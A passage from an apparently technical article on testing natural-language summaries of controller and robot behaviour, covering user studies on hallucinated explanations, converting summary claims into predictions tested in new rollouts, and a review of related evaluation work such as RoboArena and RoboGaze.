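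Participants' preferences again did not match the explanations' usefulness. They did not significantly prefer the tree-path explanations to the sample-based ones, although the sample-based ones were much worse for prediction. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of a different agent.

Participants also marked any statements they thought were false. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations, and the paper concludes that people cannot reliably detect them, but the data are too sparse to establish this. The odds of marking an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained a hallucination, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with both no ability to detect hallucinations and a very good one. Still, relying on readers to catch the errors would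 be unwise.

### Turning sentences into predictions

An engineer who can run the controller can check a summary without relying on readers or experts, by turning each sentence into a prediction and testing it in new rollouts. The table shows how this applies to some of SySLLM's claims.

| Claim | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the right-hand wall | At a wall, with no key or door in view, it turns right | Start it in many such states and count its turns |
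| It opens the red door before the blue one | The red door is the first it opens | Count which door comes first in new episodes |
| It consistently avoids lava | It never steps into lava | Start it beside lava in many positions |
| It is aware of hazards | None | Rewrite or delete the claim |

The engineer should decide before the test how often a prediction must be right. "Always" allows no exceptions, while "usually" might mean at least 80% of the time. If a claim fails, the measured rate can often replace it, as in "it turns right at 60% of walls".

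The new rollouts must vary the conditions that the sentence leaves out. Suppose the inspection arm is summarised as stopping whenever a person is near, when in fact it does so only at full belt speed. If the belt normally runs at full speed, new rollouts from ordinary operation will appear to confirm the summary. If the engineer runs ten rollouts at each of the ten belt settings, with a person near the arm every time, the arm will stop in only ten of the 100, all at full speed. The engineer can then add that condition to the sentence.

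Testing sentences one by one doesn't reveal what the summary omits. To find omissions, someone who has read only the summary can predict the controller's actions in new states, with "I can't tell" allowed as an answer. A language model could do this more cheaply, preferably not the one that wrote the summary, because a different model is less likely to share its misunderstandings.

As in prediction tests with people, a second reader should attempt the same predictions from the task description alone. The difference between the two readers' scores is a better measure of what the summary adds than either score alone. In the simulated rescue, GPT-4 correctly predicted 80% of next actions after ambiguous Rescue moves with no information about the agents' behaviour, and 85% with the tree path. The path added little because the agents were doing what one would expect. For Search, the path raised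 the score from 30% to 90%.

The check can itself go wrong, because someone has to translate the sentences into tests. If a language model does this, a person should read the tests before they are run. A vague sentence can also pass easily. The one about the red door is an example, because the task requires the controller to open that door first.

### Existing checks

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this proposal. Its program groups similar recorded states for each action and describes the frequent conditions in each group. It uses a language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. Fixed templates produce the answer, because the three language models tried for this step lost some information.

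The program then converts the text back into rules. If the same condition appears under several actions, the program keeps the action that the controller took most often under it. If a state fits no condition, the nearest condition applies. The researchers measured how many recorded states the text covered and how often the rules matched the recorded actions, then used the rules to control the system for ten episodes.

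For Mountain Car, with each measurement divided into five levels, such as "low" and "very high", the rules matched 92% of the actions and got the car out of the valley in some episodes. For a simulated moon lander, with two levels per measurement, they matched 41% on average. Making the texts easy to test also made them harder to read, since they averaged between 15 and 21 conditions, depending on the number of levels.

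Terra and colleagues calculated the match on the same 10,000 or so steps they had used to write the text, so the score may overstate how well the text predicts new behaviour. The ten episodes were new runs, but the rules controlled them, and the researchers measured reward rather than agreement with the original controller. These episodes also used the same random seeds as the first ten recorded ones. Running the original controller from new seeds and comparing its actions with the rules would address both problems.

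There seems to be little work of this kind on physical robots. In July 2026, Veronese and colleagues still described explanations of whole policies as a less mature area. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) evaluated seven general-purpose policies for real robot arms at seven universities. Evaluators chose their own tasks, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded which they preferred and why.

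A language model then wrote a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses, citing particular runs so that readers could watch the videos. The citations make it easy to check that something happened, but not how often it happens. The report also summarises the evaluators' comments more than the robot's behaviour, because the models that prepared it received only the first images of each video. For the strongest policy, most of the report's comparisons with other policies agreed with the win rates. However, those rates came from the same evaluations as the report, so the comparison tested whether the report summarised them faithfully, not whether its claims held on new rollouts.

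Automatic checking has advanced further for videos generated by world models, the scene-predicting networks behind world action models. *RoboGaze* (2026) describes a system that looks for errors in such videos of robots. Several vision-language models each look for one kind of problem, and another reviews their findings. This review raised accuracy on videos without errors from 17% to 85%, mostly by removing false alarms. A similar reviewer could check each sentence of a behaviour summary against recordings of the robot, if they covered the situations the sentence describes.

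World models could also supply the new rollouts when real ones are too slow or dangerous. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, points out that such a rollout is useful only if it ends in the same success or failure as a real one would. If the world model makes objects easier to grasp than they are, a false claim about the robot's skill could pass every generated test, so an engineer would need to repeat some of the tests on the real robot.
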